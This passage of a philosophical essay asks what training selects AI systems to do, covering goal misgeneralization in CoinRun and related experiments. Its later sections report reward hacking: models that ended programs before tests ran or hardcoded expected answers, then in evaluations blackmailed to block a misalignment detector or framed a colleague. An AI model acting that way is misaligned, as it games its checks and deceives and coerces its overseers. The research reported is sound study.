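The output is now 7.6, and the error has fallen to 5.76. A real network does the same for all its weights at once.

In reinforcement learning, the system receives a reward, a number that reflects how well things went but not what the system should have done instead. Training then adjusts the system so that it is more likely to act in ways that lead to reward.

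Nothing about SmartCredit concerned credit before its training. Cappelen and Dever point out that the same program could have ended up identifying people's political affiliation or favourite films if it had been given other data. The training therefore explains why the network has the weights it has. Selected functions depend on the same kind of historical explanation.

### What training selects

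Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, argue that training is enough like natural selection to give weights functions. Weights that reduce the error tend to stay, as traits that improve fitness do, so the function of a set of weights depends on how it reduces the error. They see the crucial difference as that mutations are random, whereas gradient descent changes the weights in the direction of lower error. They think this doesn't matter, because both processes give us a clear sense of a goal and of what counts as pursuing it normally or abnormally.

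They are right about randomness. If helpful mutations had been more common than harmful ones among ancestral frogs, striking would still have spread because of what it did. But gradient descent also differs from breeding in that the weight in the example moved to 3.8 because a calculation showed that a higher weight would do better, rather than because any network with a weight of 3.8 had already done better. A selected function is an effect that earlier items of the same type actually had, and this weight had no predecessors.

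The difference matters less over a long period of training. Suppose that after a thousand rounds, some part of SmartCredit has begun to respond to missed payments. This part affects the scores in every later round, and further adjustments would have changed it if it had made those scores worse. It therefore survives to the end of training partly because of its effect on the scores. So if training selects anything, it selects among features within one network rather than among networks.

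### Reproduction, retention and feedback

Whether this is enough depends on the theory of function. The traditional theory requires reproduction, and the parts of a network have no offspring. Engineers do choose between designs, and *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) suggests that AI models arguably undergo selection to the same degree as other artefacts. But choosing between designs would explain the functions of a design better than those of parts that emerged in training.

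Millikan's version of the theory offers another way for training to give a network functions, because it allows a mechanism to pass on functions to the new things it produces. This is how her rat acquired the purpose of avoiding soap. Similarly, engineers have kept reusing gradient descent because it produces networks with low error, so a network it produces could have the derived function of giving accurate outputs. However, Roloff's *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions* reports Garson's objection that Millikan's theory cannot give functions to behaviours acquired through conditioning.

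In *A generalized selected effects theory of function*, Garson (2016) drops the requirement that a trait reproduce to have a function. On his theory, an activity is a function of a trait if it caused the trait to reproduce more than others in a population or to be retained when others were not. Brain cells don't have offspring, but some last longer than others because of what they do. An infant may also learn that a piercing cry brings its father more reliably than a quieter cry does, and keep the piercing cry for that reason.

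Critics answered that the theory implies that rocks have functions. Soft rocks on a beach wear away and hard ones remain, but nobody thinks their hardness is *for* resisting erosion. Garson now requires the members of a population to affect one another's prospects by using shared resources, as animals do when they drink from the same pool. Rocks in a tumbler wear one another down, but they don't use up anything the others need.

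It is unclear whether training meets this condition. Successive versions of SmartCredit never exist at the same time, so they cannot share anything. Its parts do exist together, and once one part has removed most of the error, less remains to drive the growth of the others. But calling the remaining error a common resource stretches the idea of a pool. Reinforcement learning fits the condition better. A program that plays a game can make only one move at a time, so its tendencies to make different moves compete for the same opportunities, much as the infant's two cries do.

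Training most clearly meets Shea's condition, which says that learning from feedback can create functions as natural selection does. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, writes that both processes involve something whose features can persist or change, an environment, inputs from that environment, outputs that affect it, and feedback that determines which features persist.

The mention of feedback matters because many things persist on account of their effects without having functions. A leak in a gas hose might last because the gas poisons anyone who tries to repair it, but poisoning people is not the leak's function. Butlin notes that learning is itself a product of evolution or design and has a function of its own, which is a good reason to treat a trained network differently from the leak. Someone who insists that selected functions require reproduction can still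 deny that the network's parts have them, but they would also have to deny that the infant's cry has one.

If learning can create functions, those functions can conflict with evolved ones, as in Shea's case of the rat that presses a lever to stimulate its own brain. Harriet Fagerberg raised such conflicts as an objection to Garson's theory, but Garson accepts them. An AI system that goes through two kinds of training could also have conflicting functions.

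### Goals as well as functions

Butlin argues that reinforcement learning produces agents with goals, whereas supervised learning, in which the feedback specifies the right answer, produces systems that have functions but don't pursue anything, like hearts.

His example of supervised learning is AlexNet, a network from 2012 that sorts pictures into 1,000 categories. During training, it assigned a probability to each category, received the correct label and had its weights adjusted. Its label for one picture did not affect which picture came next.

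He contrasts this with DQN, a system from 2015 that learned to play Atari video games from the pixels on the screen and the score. DQN estimates how much reward will eventually follow from each action *a* in each state of the game *s*. This estimate is written Q(s, a). After every action, it adjusts the estimate in proportion to

R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

Here R is the immediate reward, Q(s′, a′) is the estimated value of the best action in the next state, and γ is a number that makes later rewards count for less.

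Suppose climbing a ladder scores nothing but leads to a prize worth 10 points, and taking the prize ends the game. All the estimates start at 0, γ is 0.9, and each adjustment covers half the difference. When the system takes the prize, the difference is 10, so the estimate for taking it rises to 5. The next time the system climbs the ladder, the difference is 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5, so the estimate for climbing rises to 2.25. After many games, this estimate approaches 9. The system will then climb the ladder even if it could instead collect a coin worth 3 points that leads to no further points.

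The system has learned to climb because climbing puts it in a position to earn reward later. Butlin calls such behaviour instrumental and says a system is an agent if it acquired its behaviour through learning that is sensitive to these effects. The system's individual features have functions, while the system as a whole has a goal, because the whole system interacts with the environment over a series of steps.

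His account depends on history as much as the theory of selected functions does. If we used supervised learning to train a second network to copy every move DQN makes, the copy would not be an agent, because the effects of the moves played no part in how it learned them. DQN would remain an agent after its training stopped.

Language models are harder to classify. They first learn to predict the next word of existing texts, and their predictions do not affect what they read next. Butlin therefore says that models with only this training are not agents, even though each word they produce in use becomes part of their next input. Engineers often train the models further by reinforcement, using people's ratings of their responses. If each word counts as an output, this training rewards words for what they make possible later in the response, and the models pass Butlin's test. But Butlin treats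 a whole sentence as one output when he discusses translation programs. If a whole response is likewise one output and the next prompt is unrelated to it, the model's outputs do not affect its later inputs, and it fails the test. A model that learns by reinforcement to carry out a long task, such as searching for documents and then reading what it finds, would pass either way.

### What the parts of a language model are for

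We can show that a whole network has a function without learning what its parts are for. Goldstein and Levinstein discuss Othello-GPT, a language model that researchers trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. The researchers then trained a second program, called a probe, to predict the board position from the model's activations, which are the temporary states of its units as it processes a game. The probe classified each of the 64 squares as black, white or empty, with an error rate of only 1.7%.

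This doesn't prove that the model keeps track of the board, because its activations might only record the moves, and the probe might have learned to work out the position from them. So the researchers altered the activations to correspond to a different position, and the model's predictions changed to suit it.

The two experiments correspond to the two halves of Sober's distinction. The probe shows that the activations correlate with the state of the board, which might be true even if this made no difference to training. The alteration shows that the model uses them. But this experiment tested only the finished network, so we still have to infer that the activations played the same part during training and that the weights producing them survived for that reason. That inference seems reasonable, since predicting legal moves is much easier for a system that registers where the pieces are.

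Goldstein and Levinstein use this idea to answer the objection that language models are trained only to predict words and so have no function of representing the world. Tracking the world may be a means of predicting words. For example, a model will predict the text of a physics book better if some of its states track the physics.

Coelho Mollo and Millière are more cautious about prediction. They ask whether a model's states can be about the world independently of how people interpret them. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) summarizes their two conditions. A state must carry information about something in the world, and a history of selection must have given it the function of carrying that information. They think text can supply the information. Most people have never encountered enriched uranium but can think about it because they learned of it from others, and a model can learn of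 it from what people write.

For the second condition, they distinguish the model's "proximate" function of predicting the next word from any "ultimate" functions it serves by doing so. Predicting a word correctly only requires matching a text, which may be false. But when people rank a model's responses partly for truthfulness, and further training favours the kind of response they ranked highly, the model acquires the function of producing true statements. A false statement is then a failure, even if it is a very likely continuation of the text.

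The function in this argument belongs to the model as a whole. Showing that a particular state has the function of carrying information about uranium would also require evidence that the state helped the model answer correctly, like the evidence from Othello.

They suggest that a model might also acquire such functions from its instructions, as when a few examples in a prompt show it how to turn colour names into numerical codes. This is harder to accept on a historical theory, because the weights don't change and the task may end after one answer.

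### Roman concrete

A 2026 conference paper, *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, rejects this reliance on history. ("Etiological" functions derive from how something came about.) It proposes that AI systems get their functions from people's intentions, because they are artefacts. A system has a "deployment function" if people design, deploy or use it to do something.

Nobody designs the individual parts of a trained network. According to the paper, Hurshman argued in 2024 that the components of opaque networks lack functions derived from intentions, because engineers don't have the necessary beliefs about how these components work.

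The paper replies with the example of ancient Roman concrete, which lasts unusually well in seawater because certain minerals in it form plates that resist fractures. The Romans knew nothing about these plates, but they wanted the concrete to withstand the sea, and the minerals helped it do so by forming the plates. The paper concludes that forming the plates was a function of the minerals. In the same way, a component of a network has a deployment function if it contributes to what people use the system for, whether or not anyone knows it does.

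Suppose a company answers factual questions with a chatbot that has learned only to predict text. Someone asks about a popular myth, and the chatbot repeats it because most of the texts it learned from do. The chatbot has succeeded if its function is to predict text, but failed if its function is the one the company gave it. The second verdict is surely the one that matters to the company and its customers. The paper argues that it also matters more to researchers who study the insides of networks, since they usually want to know why a system does well or badly at its current task.

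But the proposal seems to have the same trouble explaining broken parts as Cummins's theory of function. According to the paper, a component malfunctions when it fails to make its "characteristic" contribution, but we need a way to decide which contribution is characteristic. Looking at what the component used to do would make the proposal depend on history after all.

Deployment functions also change too easily to explain how a system came to be as it is. Suppose a dating agency buys SmartCredit and uses its scores to rank members by reliability. The program acquires a new deployment function, and so does the part that responds to missed payments, although the program's weights have not changed. If the program then ranks people badly, its new function explains why the agency is right to complain, but we have to look at the old credit cases and the assessors whose scores it learned to match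 to explain why it ranked them as it did.

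## Which goal a trained system was selected to pursue

If learning from feedback can give functions to parts of a network, as Shea and Butlin hold, the problem raised by the frog also arises for machines. A system is usually doing several things when its training rewards it, and we can ask which of them the training selected it to do. The clearest case comes from a video game. Researchers can change the game and train the system again, whereas they can't repeat the frog's evolution under different conditions.

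### The coin at the end of the level

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes the original version of CoinRun, a simple platform game built to test how well trained agents cope with unfamiliar levels. Each level starts with the character at the far left and a single coin at the far right. Hitting an obstacle kills the character. The only reward is for getting the coin, and the level ends when the character gets it, dies or runs out of time.

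Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained neural networks to play the game from the pixels on the screen. Collecting the coin earned 10 units of reward, and nothing else earned any. During training, the coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. They then tested the networks on levels where the coin was in a random place the character could reach.

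The agent still got past the enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and went on to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, in which a trained system keeps its skills in new conditions but uses them to pursue something other than the goal its training was meant to instil. They distinguish it from a failure of capability, in which the agent dies or gets stuck.

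An agent can also pick up the coin by accident when the coin lies in its path. In *CoinRun* (2023), a later paper named after the game, an agent trained on 100,000 levels got the moved coin in 59.13% of test levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The paper suggests that the trained agent may have done slightly better only because it had learned to avoid monsters, lava and getting stuck.

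Langosco and colleagues also trained agents with the coin placed at random in some of the levels. Doing this in just 2% of the training levels made the agents much more likely to go for the coin at test time, and doing it in more levels increased the effect. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), a separate paper that repeats the experiment, reports that an agent learned to collect coins anywhere in a level after training with coins only in the rightmost fifth of the level.

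It is surprising how little reward was at stake. Suppose an agent that always runs right picks up 55.5% of the randomly placed coins and never dies. If 2% of the levels have such coins, its average reward is

0.98 × 10 + 0.02 × 0.555 × 10 ≈ 9.91

An agent that always pursues the coin gets a reward of 10. This calculation uses the baseline from the 2023 paper and ignores everything else that could go wrong, but it suggests that a reward difference of about 1% can be enough to change what an agent pursues.

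### Applying the answers about the frog

During training, the agent whose coin was always at the right-hand end moved right, which brought it to the coin and produced reward. The training program then strengthened whatever had produced the moves. There are therefore three candidates for what the training selected the agent to do: move right, reach the coin, or obtain reward. Moving the coin separates the first candidate from the other two. Leaving the coin in its usual place but disconnecting it from the reward separates the third from the first two.

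| If training selected the agent to | Running past a moved coin to the end is | Reaching a disconnected coin is |
|---|---|---|
| move right | a success | a success |
| reach the coin | a failure | a success |
| obtain reward | a failure | a failure |

Philosophers developed their answers to the indeterminacy problem with frogs and toads in mind. Applying those answers to CoinRun is an extrapolation, and the philosophers might disagree with parts of it.

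Sober's causal test also rules out reaching the wall as a candidate. The wall was beside the coin in every training level, but the agent would still have received its reward if the wall had been removed, and would not have received it if the coin had been removed. The wall is like the redness of the balls in Sober's toy.

The test does not distinguish among the three candidates in the table, because each made a difference. An agent that stayed on the left would not have reached the coin, and without the coin it would have received no reward. The case has the same structure as that of the antelope's haemoglobin, where each useful effect led to the next.

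On Neander's theory, the answer depends on what the network's inner states had the function of responding to. This excludes reward, because the network's moves were based on the pixels, which did not include the reward. It also excludes the coin unless the coin's appearance affected the agent's moves during training, and the trained agent's behaviour suggests that it had little effect. If so, the states that triggered the moves had the function of responding to other things on the screen, such as enemies and obstacles, and the agent does not misperceive anything when it runs past a coin. No part of the agent is broken either, so it is in the same position as the healthy frog that swallows a pellet.

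Millikan would start from whatever turns the network's signals into moves. Moving right helped only when it took the character to the coin, so a signal that triggers a rightward move seems to mean "the coin is to the right". The signal would then be false if it occurred after the character had passed the coin.

But Millikan excludes from a signal's meaning any condition, such as gravity, that stays the same whatever the signal. In the original training levels, the coin was always to the right of the character. By her rule, the coin's direction may therefore not be part of what any signal meant, even though moving right still had the function of getting the coin. Once some coins are placed randomly, the agent can have one signal for a coin on the left and another for a coin on the right, and the rule no longer excludes the coin's direction. On her theory, the 2% of altered levels therefore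 matter more than their share of the reward suggests.

Someone who accepts indeterminacy, as Bergman does about the frog's state, would say that all three descriptions are true and that none of them is *the* goal the training selected. On this view, an agent that runs past the coin succeeds at moving right but fails at reaching the coin and obtaining reward. This seems the best account of the agent's selected function. The problem is also harder to attribute to ignorance here than in the frog's case. Nobody has a record of every strike by the frog's ancestors, but researchers could record every frame, move and reward in an agent's training, along with every change to its weights. Even a complete record would show only that the agent moved right, thereby reached the coin and thereby obtained reward.

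Moving the coin and training again would not settle which goal the first agent was selected to pursue. The new run seems to show that training would have favoured going for the coin if the properties had not coincided, and one might infer that it was selecting for that all along. This is the target-of-selection argument, with an experiment in place of speculation, and Artiga's objection still applies. The second agent has a different history, so it cannot show what caused the first agent's moves to persist.

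### Reward and fitness

The third candidate, obtaining reward, looks like the "fitness-enhancing thing" in Goode and Griffiths' objection. Reinforcement learning strengthens behaviour because it led to reward, whatever the behaviour was. If that made reward the goal, every system trained by reinforcement would have the same goal, whether it was a program that collects coins or a chatbot that answers questions about tax. It would be absurd to infer that the program wasn't selected to collect coins, just as it is absurd to infer that the polar bear's coat isn't for warmth.

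Butlin accepts a general goal of this kind, since he holds that every system trained by reinforcement acts as it does because its actions tend to bring greater reward. But he says his account does not describe having a goal in mind, or the kind of goal-directed behaviour that psychologists contrast with habit. So the CoinRun agent could have the goal of obtaining reward in Butlin's sense even if nothing inside it represents reward or guides it towards reward.

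Unlike fitness, which summarises how well an organism does, reward is a particular number that a particular program calculates. A system could learn how the program works, predict what it will reward and look for ways to raise the number. So although "obtain reward" describes everything reinforcement learning ever favoured, it can also describe a definite goal that some systems have and others lack.

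People disagree about how likely trained systems are to have that definite goal. One argument against it is that a system usually doesn't receive the reward as input. Instead, the training program uses the reward to adjust the system's weights. On this view, training strengthens whatever processes came before the reward, and those processes will usually be directed at something else, such as coins.

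A critic can reply that the distinction between pursuing reward and pursuing what earns it sometimes makes no difference. Suppose a training program sets a model's reward equal to the number of times the letter "e" appears in its answer, and the model learns to use as many as it can. The number of "e"s and the reward are then the same quantity.

If the programmers began to reward the letter "a" instead and told the model so, a model that pursues the letter "e" would carry on as before, but one that pursues reward would switch to "a". The reply therefore shows only that we cannot distinguish the two models by their behaviour during training, not that they have the same goal.

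Langosco and colleagues give another reason to expect trained systems to pursue goals other than reward. They call such a goal a proxy when it correlates with reward during training. A proxy may depend on simpler features than the rewarded outcome does, or give the system something to aim for more often. They compare this to evolution, which selected humans for genetic success but left them caring more about food and love than about the number of their descendants. They also cite earlier findings that agents with limited experience or computing power often earn more reward if they learn to pursue a proxy.

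A trained system could still pursue reward. The argument from inputs is strongest for an agent like CoinRun's, which receives only pixels. It is weaker for a language model, which learns from texts that describe training and whose instructions may mention how a program will score its work. Such a model can represent the scoring even if it never receives the score. But the fact that training rewarded the model does not show that it pursues the score, because training also rewarded every other kind of agent.

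### Selected, pursued and wanted

People easily confuse what training selected an agent to do, what the agent now pursues and what its designers wanted. Langosco and colleagues distinguish the last two, calling the reward that the agent trained on its "intended objective" and the one it appears to pursue its "behavioral objective". The reward in CoinRun was exactly right for designers who wanted an agent that collects coins, but the agent earned little of it in the new levels. When designers specify the wrong reward, by contrast, the system may earn a lot of it by doing something they didn't want.

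To find out what an agent now pursues, we have to study how it behaves. Langosco and colleagues define the question in terms of probabilities. Let τ be a path that the agent takes through its environment, R a goal it might have, p(τ | R) the probability that something pursuing R would take that path, and η(R) the probability we gave to that goal beforehand. Then

p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) η(R)

is the probability of the path if the system is pursuing some goal or other. They compare this with the probability of the path if the system is a "device", which follows fixed behaviour without pursuing anything. A system has misgeneralized its goal if it earns little reward and its paths are, on average, more probable for an agent than for a device.

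The method was tested in a small grid world. One system kept going to where the target had been during training, and the method gave a probability of more than 99.9% that it was an agent. Another system had in effect memorized a single path and got stuck when it started elsewhere. The method gave a probability of about 7% that this system was an agent.

The same approach can compare two goals. After we observe a path, the probability of each goal is proportional to p(τ | R) η(R). During CoinRun's training, an agent that pursues the coin and an agent that moves right take the same paths, so p(τ | R) is the same for both and the comparison depends entirely on the prior, η(R). Suppose we then move the coin, and a coin-seeker would run past it 1% of the time and a right-mover 45% of the time. If we thought the two goals equally likely before, a single run past the coin makes "move right" 45 times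 as likely as "reach the coin".

An agent's behaviour in a new situation can show what it pursues even if the record of its training leaves its selected function indeterminate. Langosco and colleagues used such behaviour to separate two more candidate goals, moving right and moving to the end wall. They changed the wall so that the character could pass through it. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and each time it went through and kept moving right.

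The agent had two parts. During training, a "critic" estimated how much reward would follow from each situation, and an "actor" chose the moves and learned to bring about situations that the critic rated highly. In tests on 950 images, the critic's estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference. In the episodes with the permeable wall, the estimate was highest when the character was touching the wall and hadn't yet passed it. Surprisingly, the actor went straight past the wall anyway.

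According to Sober's test, training did not select the agent to reach the wall, but the agent's critic still learned to value being next to it. Touching the wall earned nothing, but the wall was a reliable sign of reward throughout training, and the critic could use it as one. What the agent was selected to do is therefore a poor guide to what the critic would do in new conditions.

Another of their experiments shows that a trained agent can clearly prefer one feature even when selection did not favour it over another. They trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line placed at random in a maze, then gave it a choice between a red diagonal line and a yellow gem. In the 102 trials where it could reach the gem without crossing the line, it went for the gem 89% of the time. Every target in training was both yellow and a line, so the agent could have found its reward by following either feature.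 It is hard to find anything in that training that favoured colour over shape. The agent's strong preference for colour presumably arose because networks of this kind learn colour more easily.

Their third kind of case resembles the low and high descriptions of the frog's strike. An agent earned reward only for opening chests, which required keys. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, but the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, as if collecting keys were the end rather than the means. Half of the keys were useless. On a user-based account, the function of collecting keys was to open chests. That would be a reasonable description, but it would have led us to expect the agent to stop collecting keys once it had enough.

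The gap between selection and later behaviour also arises outside games. Any rule a system learns has to cover cases that never came up in training, and rules that give the same results in past cases can give different results in new ones, as with the hoverfly's turns. Even if Millikan is right about which rule selection favours, the rule a network has learned depends on which features are easy for it to learn and on what it had already learned.

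### The same behaviour under different instructions

In 2025 and 2026, researchers trained language models on much the same behaviour while changing how the training presented it. Most of these experiments used inoculation prompting, in which the training examples include an instruction to show some unwanted trait. After training, the researchers remove the instruction and test whether the model still shows the trait.

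In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) took short maths questions and rewrote the answers in capitalised Spanish. A model trained on these examples also answered quite different questions in capitalised Spanish. The researchers then trained a model on the same examples, but put the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" before each one. When tested without that instruction, this model answered in English, still often in capitals. Training with an instruction about capitals instead produced a model that answered in Spanish without capitals.

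These models learned from correct answers rather than reward, but the case has the same structure as CoinRun. Two properties always occurred together in training, and which one carried over depended on something other than the answers. Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the trait less surprising, so training makes less of a general change to the model. Gradient descent changes a model to reduce its error, and if the instruction already leads the model to answer in Spanish, the Spanish adds little to the error and so causes little change.

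Training had to build different features in the two cases, even though the answers were the same, so it would be wrong to describe this as one selection with two outcomes.

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a different paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, tested the technique on a false clue. They trained a model to score the sentiment of restaurant reviews from 0 to 4, using reviews selected so that all those mentioning ambiance had a score of 3 or 4 and all others had 0, 1 or 2. In the test, they reversed this connection. A model trained in the ordinary way relied on the clue and lost accuracy. Telling the model during training to give higher scores to reviews that mention ambiance prevented most of the loss. Instructions that named another concept, such as food or shoe size, worked much worse.

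They also trained a model on programming solutions that passed the visible test by writing in the expected answer but failed on other inputs. This is a form of reward hacking, scoring well by exploiting a flaw in how a task is scored. With two of four instructions that asked for such solutions, the trained model wrote correct programs more often than it had before training, although every training example was a hack.

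How well the technique works can depend on small differences in wording. In a task designed to teach a model to agree with its user, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked far better than "Respond as if the above solution is correct". Instructions that produced the unwanted behaviour more strongly before training generally worked better, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.90 in four settings. In a fifth, none of the instructions produced the behaviour before training, so choosing between them this way failed.

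### When reward hacking spreads

The question matters more when a narrow habit affects how a system behaves elsewhere. In emergent misalignment, training a model on one kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, makes it deceptive or harmful in unrelated situations. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) cites *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., 2025) as showing that reinforcement learning can have this effect. Models that learned to cheat on programming tasks also sabotaged safety research and reasoned about harmful goals. Telling the models that cheating was acceptable prevented most of this, though they still cheated.

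Jose and Stastny repeated the experiment with an openly available model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They trained it on 103 programming problems whose tests were wrong, so that an honest solution would fail. The model could pass by ending the program before the tests ran or by writing in the answers the tests expected. In five of the ten training runs, the researchers also told the model in its instructions that reward hacking counted as aligned behaviour in this case.

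They then scored each model on ten measures of misalignment and took the average. One measure was whether the model would use blackmail to stop a company from installing a system that could detect misalignment. Another was whether it would frame a colleague for breaking financial rules. Models that learned to hack without the added instruction scored between 0.25 and 0.36. Those that learned to hack with the instruction scored about the same as models that had never learned to hack.

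Without the added instruction, a hack both passed the tests and was a way of cheating. Sober's test easily distinguishes these two properties, because the scoring program rewarded passed tests and would have given the same reward if everybody had approved of how the model passed them. The training therefore selected the hacks for passing tests, not for being illicit. But how the model behaved afterwards seems to have depended on whether the hacks were illicit. As with the wall in CoinRun, a property that did not contribute to the reward had a large effect on what the system learned.

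Jose and Stastny also tried to change the model's view of hacking before reinforcement learning began. They trained it on about 56,000 invented documents that described reward hacking as a helpful way for developers to find weaknesses. The model then spoke well of reward hacking, even when the researchers argued against it. The researchers expected that learning to hack would now do less harm, but the four models trained this way scored between 0.37 and 0.55, worse than any of the models that had learned to hack without the documents. They suspect that the documents strengthened the model's existing link between hacking and misalignment.

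A second set of documents had the intended effect. These described reward hackers as people who judge actions by their consequences, a connection the model did not already make. After learning to hack, the model gave reasons based on consequences much more often when asked ethical questions. Neither the documents alone nor learning to hack alone had this effect.

The reinforcement learning gave the same rewards for the same hacks whether or not the model had read these documents, and those rewards had nothing to do with ethics. The model's history does explain the result if it includes the documents. But it does so through what the model associated with hacking, and no theory of selected functions counts those associations as part of what the hacks were selected *for*.

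These results come from one model and one set of tasks, and other results have been less clear. At the UK AI Security Institute, Golechha, Black and Bloom repeated the work of MacDiarmid and colleagues with four open models in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (2026). The models reliably learned to hack, but broader misalignment was inconsistent. Among the most misaligned models that had learned about the hacks from their instructions, the average rate of misaligned answers was only 4.0% to 6.4%.

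They also trained one of the models six times, each time with a different instruction, ranging from a request to hack to a statement that hacking is misaligned. The model learned to hack every time. On two of the tests, including the one about framing a colleague, the most misalignment occurred with instructions that should have prevented it. One run per instruction is weak evidence that the technique fails, but it shows that nobody can yet rely on a change of framing to have the expected effect.

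Even when the technique seems to work, the unwanted behaviour may remain under some conditions. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found that inoculated models which behaved well in ordinary tests could still act badly when a prompt resembled the instruction from their training, even if the prompt was harmless or meant the opposite.

Diluting the bad examples had a similar result. When a fifth of GPT-4o's training examples contained insecure code and the rest were ordinary helpful conversations, fewer than 0.4% of its answers to standard questions were misaligned. The share rose to 22.3% when the researchers asked it to format its answers like code. The standard questions alone could not reveal this, just as CoinRun levels with the coin at the right-hand end could not reveal that the agent would run past a coin placed elsewhere.
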